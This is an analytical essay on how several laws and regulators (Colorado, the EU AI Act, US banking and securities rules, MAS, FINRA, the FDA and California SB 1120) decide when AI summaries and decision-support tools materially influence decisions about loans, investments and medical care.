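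The result changes if the page includes the phrase "poor repayment history". That phrase characterises the applicant, so the conditional exemption depends on whether the phrase materially influenced the refusal. The officer read nothing else and reached a decision consistent with it, so the August presumption would apply and the bank would have little to rebut it with. The tool exemption is also less secure, because the applicant can argue that software which judges a borrower is no longer used "solely" to summarise.

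Without the exemptions, even the purely factual summary would have met Colorado's test. It was more than a minimal factor because it was the officer's only source. It also changed the outcome, because the officer would have approved the loan if it had included the letter. An output can therefore meet both conditions of "materially influence" while the exemptions leave the applicant with no rights under the Act.

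### The EU's exemptions for listed systems

The AI Act instead presumes that a system intended for an Annex III use is high-risk unless the provider can show that an exemption in Article 6(3) applies. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a system without material influence as one with no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making".

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain how to apply this. The Commission acknowledges in them that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It issued them for consultation and may change them before adopting a final version. But they are the most detailed official account of where material influence begins in EU law.

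Article 6(3) has four exemptions, and a system needs to fit only one. Because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, the European Commission wants providers to interpret them narrowly.

*Narrow procedural tasks* include converting scanned documents into text, detecting duplicates and sorting school applications by the grade applied for. In an example about visas, software files each document in a fixed folder, such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary". It could be exempt as long as it doesn't filter out or hide documents, label any of them as "useful" or "less useful", or assess anyone's credibility.

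Software improves completed human work only if a person has already done the work and reached a result, which the software then refines without materially changing it. Software that corrects the wording of an officer's refusal letter could qualify, but software that drafts the letter before the officer has decided could not, because there is no completed work to improve.

Software that detects patterns in past decisions compares a completed decision with earlier ones and flags departures from the pattern. A flag may lead to a different decision, but only after a person has properly reviewed the discrepancy and the evidence behind the original assessment.

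A preparatory task comes before the assessment begins, and its possible effect on that assessment must be very low. The recital mentions indexing, searching, processing and linking.

The last exemption is the one most obviously relevant to a summariser. The Commission would exempt an output meant to inform a human's assessment only if it is a "general input", such as supplementary information. A specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case is too decisive to qualify. The draft gives the example of a tool that supplies officials deciding on public benefits with the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. This tool could be exempt because it neither analyses nor evaluates the individual case.

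A summary of one applicant's file fits neither description. It isn't general, because it concerns a single case, and it isn't a recommendation. A provider could argue that condensing a file counts as "processing", which the recital lists. But the Commission treats the task's role in the process and its closeness to the final decision as decisive, and the loan officer decided immediately after reading the page. The visa example also counts against the provider, because a summary that leaves out a letter hides it from anyone who reads only the summary. Under the draft's narrow approach, the bank's summariser probably doesn't qualify, though a provider could conclude in good faith that it does.

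### Profiling, and who makes the assessment

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. "Profiling" has the same meaning here as in the SCHUFA case. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. Listing an applicant's payslips by date would presumably not be profiling either. Describing the applicant's income as irregular probably is, if the provider designed the system to make such comments. The summariser would then be high-risk, however early in the process the bank used it.

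The provider makes this assessment itself and has a financial interest in the result. National market surveillance authorities supervise the assessment and can look beyond the provider's own label, because the intended purpose includes what the provider writes in instructions, advertisements and technical documents. A provider that forbids lending decisions in its terms of service but advertises the product with pictures of loan files would still be subject to the rules.

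If a provider presents a general-purpose AI tool as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Under this approach, an ordinary AI assistant that summarises any document could be high-risk. In Colorado, CCIA requested nearly the opposite presumption for general-purpose tools.

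The bank may also become responsible for the classification. If it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, it can acquire the provider's obligations. This could apply to a bank that bought software to index documents and then set it up to assess borrowers. The draft does not discuss officers who gradually stop opening the files while the software and its official purpose stay the same.

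### Split systems and agents

Providers might avoid the high-risk class by dividing a system into modules that could each be presented as procedural or preparatory. For example, one module extracts figures from the payslips, another orders the documents, and a third writes a page of text. To prevent this, the Commission assesses the modules together where their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The whole system is then high-risk, even if some modules would be exempt on their own.

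The same applies to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and choosing their own next action. If an agent calls the extraction, ordering and writing modules in turn, they are assessed by the purpose their linked actions serve. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. A duplicate detector that the bank runs on its archive might keep its exemption, but the module that extracts figures for the summary would not, because the officer relies on those figures to understand the applicant's income.

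The rule is sound in principle, but applying it requires knowing how the parts fit together. A company that sells only the extraction module may not know that officers base refusals on a page containing its figures. Colorado's Act has no comparable rule for assessing several tools as a whole. It treats the maker of a component as a developer if the maker designed it for use in covered technology, unless someone built the component in without the maker's knowledge. But the tool exemption refers to "a tool", so a bank could describe its summariser, translator and drafting software as three exempt tools. The attorney general's best reply would be that an officer who uses them together to decide on loans isn't using any of them solely to present information.

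The EU duties for systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. Many existing products may be exempt for longer. According to the draft, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, given as 2 August 2026, only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must in any case comply by 2 August 2030.

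### The same summariser under both laws

Small changes to the summary's text can alter its legal position, and their effect differs between the two laws. The table assumes that the provider sells the tool for assessing mortgage applications from private customers and that the officer reads only the summary.

| What the page contains | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and amounts copied from the file, with the decisive letter left out | Probably exempt, whichever exemption applies | Uncertain, but probably high-risk on the draft's narrow reading |
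| The same, plus "income irregular" | Exempt if the tool still counts as used "solely" to summarise; otherwise probably covered | Probably profiling, and therefore high-risk |
| The same, plus "recommend refusal" | Covered, unless the bank rebuts the presumption of influence | High-risk |

The EU's approach is stricter for this product, but it depends on the purpose for which the provider sells it. If the provider had sold the same software for searching archives and consistently excluded lending, it would not have been high-risk when it left the provider, however heavily the bank's officers later relied on it. Colorado's definition is better suited to detecting such reliance because it applies to how someone actually used the output in a particular decision. But the tool exemption removes much of that advantage by excluding summarisers before anyone considers their effect.

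### Should summaries be exempt?

The case for exempting them is stronger than the mortgage example makes it seem. Decision-makers have always relied on summaries by clerks, junior lawyers and case workers, and the law doesn't normally require a new review when a clerk's memo leaves something out. AI summaries can also improve a decision. An officer with twenty files to read may overlook a letter on page 47 that software would have put at the top, and a translation tool lets the same officer read bank statements in Polish. If every such use could lead to notices and reviews, some banks would stop using the tools, and their officers might skim the files instead.

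An exemption based on what a tool does is also easy to apply in advance, whereas the tool's influence often becomes clear only after a decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warns more broadly that the August draft could cover ordinary business activity that the Act was never meant to reach.

Other laws give some protection. Federal credit law requires American lenders to give refused applicants a notice with the main reasons or an offer to supply them. An applicant who learns that the reason was two missed payments can send the letter again and ask the bank to read it. Under Colorado's Act, using ADMT also doesn't excuse discrimination or any other breach of the law.

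That answer works for this applicant, but only because lenders must give reasons and the applicant can guess from them what the officer didn't see. A rejected job applicant often gets no reasons. The comparison with clerks is also weaker than it looks, because clerks make different mistakes from one another, and an officer can ask a clerk what else was in the file. If software tends to leave out letters from third parties, it may do so in every file the bank receives.

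Enforcement is also difficult in Colorado. The bank does not have to tell applicants about an exempt tool, so they have no reason to complain about it, and the attorney general, the only official who can act, is unlikely to hear of the problem. The privacy group EPIC testified at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility. EPIC was objecting to the rules in general, but its criticism fits the tool exemption well.

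Colorado's conditional exemption is better designed than its tool exemption. It covers tools that arrange documents, but stops covering a summary once the text evaluates the applicant and that evaluation affects the result. The legislature could have applied only the conditional exemption to summaries and kept the tool exemption for translation, routing and similar work. That still would not have helped the applicant whose letter was left out of the summary, because the condition depends on the summary containing an inference, and this one contained none.

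## Banking and investment: oversight scaled to materiality

Colorado's Act would not help the mortgage applicant whose letter the summary left out, because a missing letter is not an inference. American securities law has covered omissions for decades, and it defines materiality so that a fact can be material because a document omits it. Bank supervisors also use the word "material", but they use it to describe how important a tool is to the bank, and they expect closer oversight of more important tools.

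An example from business lending shows how much these meanings differ. A furniture maker asks a bank for $5 million. An AI tool reads two hundred pages of accounts, tax returns and contracts and writes a credit memo, which describes the borrower to the people who decide on the loan. The four-page memo correctly reports that sales and profits have grown for three years, but it omits a one-page letter in which the largest customer, which accounts for 40% of sales, ends its contract. The memo gives no score or recommendation. After reading it, the credit committee approves the loan. This time the omission hurts the bank, and the AI Act's entry on credit doesn't apply because the borrower is a company.

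### The "total mix" of information

The US Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries held about a third of TSC's voting shares when the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve a takeover deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking for their votes left out facts about National's control over TSC and the terms of the deal. The appeal court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, meaning that disclosing it would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

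The Court added that a shareholder doesn't have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would have carried real weight in a reasonable person's deliberations. Colorado's condition that an output must affect the outcome is stricter, at least on the reading that favours the bank.

The customer's letter is plainly material by the Supreme Court's standard. A reasonable lender would want to know that the borrower is about to lose 40% of its sales, even if the committee might have approved the loan anyway at a higher rate. The letter missing from the mortgage summary would also be material, since it changes what the two missed payments mean.

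Size alone is a poor guide to materiality. Accountants had long treated an error of less than 5% in an item such as net income as immaterial. Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), issued by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accepted 5% as a first step but rejected sole reliance on it. A smaller error can matter for reasons such as turning a loss into a profit or hiding a change in the trend of earnings. If a company earned $100 million last year and $99 million this year, overstating this year's figure by $2 million is an error of about 2%, but it makes a decline look like growth. Page coverage has the same limitation. If a memo leaves out only the customer's letter, which is one page in two hundred, the software supplier could still truthfully advertise that its memos cover 99.5% of the pages in a file, but that figure doesn't measure the importance of the missing page.

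Securities law also distinguishes silence from half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the anti-fraud rule's main provision on statements when a company says nothing on a subject, but can sue when an omission makes something the company did say misleading. The Court compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits to having had dessert. An omission from an AI summary is nearly always of the second kind, because the summary exists to give an account of the file. In this memo, the statement "Sales have grown for three years" is true but misleading.

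No law requires a bank to apply this standard to its internal memos, and a breach in securities law leads to liability rather than human review. For assessing summaries, though, it has a large advantage over Colorado's test because the reader is hypothetical. A reviewer can compare the memo with the source record and consider what a reasonable lender would have wanted to know, without having to reconstruct what a committee member was thinking. Reading the source record takes time, so a bank could do this for a sample of memos but hardly for all of them.

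The phrase "made available" also gives the bank a defence. If a loan officer mentioned the lost customer at the meeting, the committee knew about it and the omission from the memo did no damage. But if the letter sat in a shared folder that every member could open and none did, the bank could still say that the information was available. That defence is hard to accept when the committee had commissioned the memo so that it would not have to open the folder.

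### Model risk at American banks

Bank supervisors assess materiality by starting with the tool rather than the reader. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies issued guidance that the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), replacing SR 11-7 from 2011. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from using models, including from decisions that people base on their output.

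A model's materiality depends on both its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is the significance of the output to the bank's business decisions, and it is usually greater when the model affects a larger portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risk. In a hypothetical example, a model that estimates losses on $40 billion of mortgages would be material by exposure alone. The same formula applied to $50 million of overdrafts might not be material unless the bank also used the result in a calculation its regulators require.

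Testing, validation (checking that the model performs as expected) and monitoring should be more rigorous for more material models. The agencies also describe "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. This resembles meaningful human review, but the experts examine the model rather than individual loans. SR 26-2 does not require a bank to have a person reconsider a refused loan application.

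If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than keep track of the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make its use material. These checks are a sensible safeguard against drift, which a classification by intended purpose can miss. The agencies also suggest further analysis when a bank uses a model beyond its original application. They note that even a sound model with accurate output can be very risky if misused.

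But the guidance is designed around financial loss. If a model wrongly turns down a hundred creditworthy families, the bank forgoes some interest, and the families may be unable to buy the homes they wanted. The bank could reasonably rate the model's materiality as low based on its own loss alone, although lending laws still apply. The guidance also has limited force. The agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

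### Why the credit memo falls outside

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The memo about the furniture maker describes the company in prose and repeats figures from the accounts, but it estimates nothing, so the tool that wrote it doesn't fit the definition. The 2011 guidance also required a model's output to be quantitative, though its inputs could be qualitative.

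A footnote in SR 26-2 describes generative AI (which produces text and other content) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the guidance. The exclusion applies even though a language model is statistical, since it calculates a probability for each possible next word. If a language model wrote "probability of default: 4%", which is a quantitative estimate, SR 26-2 would still not cover it.

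A bank might also combine old and new software, with a conventional statistical model calculating the 4% and the AI tool copying it into the memo. The guidance covers the statistical model, which the bank should validate and monitor if it is material, but not the tool that writes the surrounding paragraphs. Those paragraphs might call 4% "comfortably within the bank's appetite" or "high for the sector", and that description could influence the committee more than the number does. A bank that follows SR 26-2 closely could therefore have excellent evidence about the figure but none about the text that interprets it.

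Under the footnote, banks should still use their own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls they need for any tool outside the guidance. In American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, in the same publication, suggests that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and not necessarily because they think governance is unimportant. Both are probably right. A careful bank will apply the principles of SR 26-2 to its memo writer, but the guidance sets no specific standard that a bank would violate by failing to do so.

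The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced in its bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned and noted that such a request imposes no new rules. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a report in which the OCC wrote that banks may consider expanding their use of both kinds of AI for "material financial decisions". The agencies' guidance on materiality, however, does not cover generative AI.

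### Singapore and the meaning of reliance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, made the opposite choice about scope. Its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026, cover every financial institution and every form of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. They therefore cover the credit memo tool whether or not it produces a number. An institution that buys the tool from a supplier is still accountable for it, because the guidelines hold institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

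MAS wants institutions to apply the guidelines in proportion to their risks, so being covered does not mean heavy oversight. Under the draft it put out for consultation in November 2025, a bank would work out that proportion by drawing up an inventory of its uses of AI and then assessing the risk materiality of each one. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* lists three factors to assess. Impact is the harm that a failure could do to the institution, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, its application and the data. Reliance depends on the AI's autonomy and the amount of human oversight in the process it supports.

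Impact includes effects on customers, so a bank would have to consider the families in the earlier example as well as its own lost interest. The credit memo would probably score fairly high on impact because the loan is for $5 million, and at least moderately on complexity because the tool has to interpret contracts and accounts.

Reliance is the factor on which a tool that only informs staff could be rated too low. The tool takes no action and has no authority, and three experienced people make the decision. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) paraphrases the factor as "the degree of human involvement or oversight". A bank that judged this from its organisation chart would rate human involvement as high and reliance as low.

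The same bank might rate it differently after watching the committee at work. If the members read only the memo, they are present for the decision but can't oversee anything the memo leaves out. "The degree of human oversight" can fairly be read as depending on how much the members review. An assessor would then need to know how often they look at the file, which an inventory form with a yes/no box for "human makes final decision" will not record.

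International work comes closer to the second reading. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, lists among the sources of risk both the feasibility of human oversight and the "level of reliance on the AI use case's outputs". Reliance is how much people depend on what the tool produces, which is separate from how much the tool may do by itself. The report only offers a set of practices to choose from and is not binding, but reliance would fit the credit committee better than autonomy does.

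The Financial Stability Board also separates materiality from risk. A use is material if it matters to the institution's viability, critical operations or legal duties. A use can be risky without being material, and the report gives the example of an AI agent that does an unimportant task but has access to a lot of sensitive data. Banks often try AI in minor operations and then extend it to critical ones, so the report recommends reassessing materiality at regular intervals and at milestones such as a decision to scale up. If a committee gradually stops reading files, it passes no milestone, so only the regular reassessment could detect the change.

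How a bank combines its ratings matters as much as the ratings themselves. On a hypothetical scale from 1 to 3, the memo tool might get 3 for impact, 2 for complexity and 1 for reliance. Averaging these scores gives 2, but taking the highest gives 3, which would put the tool under the bank's closest supervision. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* predicts that, under the draft, AI in regulated activities such as credit decisions will face stricter standards of human oversight and testing. This suggests that a low reliance score would do little to reduce the bank's obligations.

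The first two main sections of the guidelines apply from 7 October 2027 and the other two from 7 October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). According to Digital Policy Alert, the first two cover oversight and risk management systems, and the other two cover life-cycle controls and capability. The draft placed human oversight of individual tools among the life-cycle controls. If the final guidelines do the same, a bank could have the memo writer in its inventory with a risk rating for a year before MAS expects the matching controls on human oversight. MAS will consult again in 2027 on agentic AI, and it is separately working with the industry on safeguards for financial agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*).

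### Counting the recipients

For brokers in the United States, the trigger for review is the size of the audience, not the importance of the tool or how much anyone relies on it. Since 2013, Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers, has classed a written message as a retail communication if a firm makes it available to more than 25 retail investors within any 30 days. A principal, who is an appropriately licensed supervisor, must approve it before the firm uses it. A message to 25 or fewer retail investors in that period is correspondence, which nobody has to approve in advance. The firm must still supervise correspondence, but it has some freedom to decide which messages to check.

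The rule has exceptions, for instance for retail communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Otherwise, applying it only requires counting recipients. If a broker uses AI to draft a note recommending a bond fund and sends it to 26 retail clients in a month, a principal has to read it first, however much of the note the AI wrote. FINRA confirmed in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

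So this trigger avoids the problem that Colorado and the EU face. A firm can't escape review by describing its software as a summariser, and the duty doesn't lapse as brokers come to trust the drafts. But audience size is a poor measure of harm to one person. Software could draft a message urging a retired client to put all their savings into a single risky product, and the broker could send it without approval because it has one recipient. Other rules on suitable advice would apply, but they would not require a second person to review the message before it went out.

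AI also makes the 25-person threshold harder to apply. The rule suits a letter that someone writes once and copies to many people. A broker can now ask a tool for four hundred messages about the same fund, each mentioning the client's age, holdings and grandchildren. If these count as separate messages, each is correspondence, whereas if they are versions of one message, it is a retail communication and needs approval. Treating them as one message is closer to the purpose of the rule, since one flaw in the instructions would reach every client, but the more the wording varies, the better the firm's argument that they are separate. To be safe, a firm could have a principal approve the instructions and a sample of the results, although the rule refers to approving communications, not prompts.

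The furniture maker's credit memo falls outside Rule 2210 because it goes to a committee inside a bank and not to investors. If the bank's brokerage arm packaged the loan into notes and used the memo's description of the borrower in a brochure for three hundred retail customers, the rule would cover the brochure and a principal would have to approve it. The rule also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission would make the communication misleading, so the securities-law standard would then apply to the missing letter. The principal might not catch the omission, because the brochure would read well without the letter and only someone who went back to the loan file would know that the largest customer had left.

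## Medicine: whether a clinician can check the basis of the advice

A principal can approve a brochure in good faith without learning what its author left out. American law addresses part of this problem for medical software. Whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis of its advice. If it counts, its maker must meet Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements, which can include getting clearance or approval before selling it. In health insurance, the trigger is the decision rather than the software, and under some rules only a clinician may refuse to cover care as medically unnecessary.

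Suppose a doctor is treating a woman with pneumonia whose medical record is four hundred pages long. One AI tool recommends an antibiotic and another summarizes the record in one page. A scanned letter from another hospital describes a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, but nobody copied it into the record's allergy list, and the summary leaves it out. The doctor prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

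### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

Congress exempted some software of this kind in 2016. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, a software function must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
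3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). For example, one blood glucose result is medical information, but continuous glucose monitor readings form a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device.

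Unlike in most of the earlier rules, the opportunity for human review here keeps the trigger from being met. The software is exempt from regulation because a clinician is supposed to be able to catch its mistakes, so the exemption's value to patients depends on how well clinicians can actually do that.

The FDA recommends that software makers state who should use their product and for which patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also show what is unknown or missing for the individual patient. One of the agency's examples of software that meets the criterion on independent review lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, names the guidelines behind them, shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria, and indicates whether any expected data were missing from the record.

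In another example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The doctor has enough time and training to assess the underlying studies, but the maker doesn't adequately disclose which parts of the record the software considers, how the cases are distributed across sites and patient groups, or which variables influenced the suggestions. The software therefore fails the test, and the FDA would regulate it as a device even though a qualified person makes every decision.

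Software for urgent decisions also fails this test, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice. The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure. The FDA distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. An example of the second error is a doctor who doesn't ask about allergies because the summary didn't mention any.

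However, the criterion concerns the software's intended purpose. Software designed to let doctors check the guideline behind an antibiotic recommendation can still be exempt even if every doctor in a hospital accepts the recommendation without opening the guideline. The statute allows the health secretary to end the exemption for a particular function whose use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first publish a proposed order, explain the evidence and allow at least thirty days for comment. One factor to consider is again whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice, but the statute doesn't mention whether they review it.

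### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The new guidance replaced a 2022 version that had annoyed many developers. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, and that they thought some of the FDA's conditions had no basis in the statute.

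The main change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device, along with software that calculates a patient's risk of a specific disease. As Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain, the agency still considers that a specific output or directive fails the criterion on recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This is enforcement discretion, which the agency can withdraw later. Its examples show how narrow the distinctions are:

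| Software | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if it uses | FDA still oversees it as a device if |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts cardiovascular events | Weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic | Symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose an infection |
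| Drafts a summary of findings for a radiology report, with a diagnostic recommendation | The radiologist's own findings | It also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Chooses a care pathway for back pain | History and documented findings in chronic cases | The pain is acute and due to trauma or another emergency |

Software that recommends one antibiotic influences a doctor more than software that lists five, because the doctor only has to agree rather than choose. The FDA's 2022 approach therefore tied regulation loosely to the strength of the software's influence, and the new policy weakens that link. More now depends on whether clinicians can check the basis of the advice, but the FDA has become less demanding about that as well. Makers can summarize their general approach in as much detail as suits the user, and should put the information most relevant to the decision first.

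There is a good argument for this, since a doctor who receives twelve pages on statistical methods will probably read none of them. But the maker then decides which facts about its own product are relevant, and a doctor can't easily question a weakness that the maker left out as a detail. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change for companies with complex or secret algorithms. They also wonder whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, and note that it made these changes without asking for public comment.

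### Summaries of patient records

The doctor in the pneumonia example can check the antibiotic recommendation quite well, since the software shows the guideline and its inputs, including an empty allergy list. That list matches the AI summary because neither includes the scanned letter. The doctor can therefore check the recommendation as the FDA intended and still miss the allergy recorded in the letter.

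A record can be summarised accurately in many different ways. Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in the medical journal JAMA in January 2024 that differences in "length, organization, and tone could all nudge clinician interpretations", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports that when they gave ChatGPT-4 identical prompts about identical discharge documents, the summaries listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the history. Summaries of earlier admissions also differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned a concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia.

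They also found a one-word error in a summary of a chest X-ray report. The report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever". Together these symptoms are typical of pneumonia, so the error could lead a doctor to a diagnosis they would not otherwise have made.

Goodman, Yi and Morgan thought that most AI summarisers would escape FDA oversight because they produce general text rather than predictions or numerical estimates. They called the FDA's 2022 guidance an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding regulation. The 2026 guidance does not close this gap, although it is not entirely clear which exemption would apply to a summariser.

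The most obvious candidate is a separate exclusion for electronic patient records. It covers software that stores or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, if several conditions are met. One is that the function isn't intended to interpret or analyse the record for diagnosis or treatment. Software that displays all four hundred pages of a record could qualify, but if it selects one page's worth, it has arguably analysed the record, so its maker might prefer to rely on the decision-support exemption.

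The guidance helps the maker somewhat on that point, because it lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet the criterion on recommendations. But one program under that heading recommends assessments before a patient leaves hospital, such as a pain assessment, and another collects possible post-operative instructions for the discharge papers. Neither condenses a whole record for a doctor who is choosing a treatment. The radiology summary in the table is a closer match, but the radiologist has already examined the image and written the findings, so they can recognise a draft that misstates them. The pneumonia doctor has never seen the letter, so they can't check the summary in this way.

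The criterion on independent review is also hard to apply to a summary. The basis of a summary is the record, and a maker can say that any doctor is free to open it, though this defence is no better than the bank's about its shared folder. A maker could also argue that a summary which recommends nothing has no recommendation whose basis needs review. Under the guidance, recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". This would help if the antibiotic software took the summary as its input, but not if the doctor reads the summary and then chooses the drug unaided.

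*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) examines the one-sentence summaries that emergency doctors use to support rapid decisions. The FDA would deny the exemption to software that gives recommendations for urgent decisions, because nobody has time to check the recommendations. The same reasoning should apply to an AI-written sentence that determines how a doctor views the patient, but the guidance doesn't address that case.

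### Omissions and links back to the record

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of written comments from ten physicians on AI summaries built into their record system. Most of the feedback was positive, but the physicians commonly reported inaccuracies. They mentioned missing and confusing information more often than invented facts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the notes called it "moderate", an error that could have led to inappropriate treatment.

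*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, found the opposite weakness. Clinicians rated the AI's summaries better than their colleagues' at avoiding omissions, but worse at leaving out clutter. They agreed that 91.9% of the human summaries contained no superfluous information, compared with only 40.5% of the AI ones. These results may partly reflect a trade-off, since a longer summary omits less but makes important information harder to find. They also show that AI summaries aren't necessarily less complete than the human ones they replace, which a fair regulator would have to take into account. Both studies report clinicians' opinions of the summaries, which don't establish how often a summary changed a patient's treatment.

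One response is to make summaries easier to check. The system in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* links key details to the source documents, and in a small trial the physicians who relied on it often finished reviewing charts faster without losing accuracy. The links suit independent review because a doctor can use them to verify what the summary says, but they don't reveal a letter that the summary leaves out. The system also works through a fixed set of questions for each disease (here, heart failure) instead of letting the software select what to include, which may help more with omissions. A similar set for infections could require a search of scanned letters for drug reactions.

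Goodman, Yi and Morgan wanted standards that test summaries for more than accuracy, and clinical trials before hospitals adopt the tools widely. They also asked the FDA to state that certain prompts, such as a request to summarise the history "relevant to the risk of heart failure", turn a summariser into a device. The 2026 guidance contains no such statement. A maker cannot easily confine a language model to exempt tasks. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested two popular models, and both readily gave device-like advice despite instructions to stay within the FDA's rules. A hospital may buy a summariser and find that its doctors ask it for diagnoses.

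### Denials that only a clinician may make

Most of these classification questions don't arise under insurance rules. California's SB 1120 covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to help judge whether care is medically necessary. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

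Under AGORA's text of *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. An insurer that refuses care must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

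This is a trigger by action, so a refusal sets it off however little the software contributed. Unlike Colorado's Act, SB 1120 has no exemption for tools that only summarise. An insurer's summariser would have to be open to inspection, undergo periodic review, and not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient. Regulators can impose administrative penalties on insurers that break the rules on these reviews, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, *SB 1120*.

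SB 1120's weak point is that it requires an insurer's physician to review the patient's clinical history but not to open the original record. Colorado's definition of meaningful review, by contrast, mentions primary evidence. A physician might refuse a patient a longer stay in a rehabilitation centre after reading a one-page AI summary that omits a therapist's note that the patient fell twice that week. The patient could argue that a summary isn't the history. The insurer would answer that its physicians relied on nurses' notes for decades before AI. SB 1120's clause on indirect harm gives the patient a second and perhaps better argument if someone discovers the omission.

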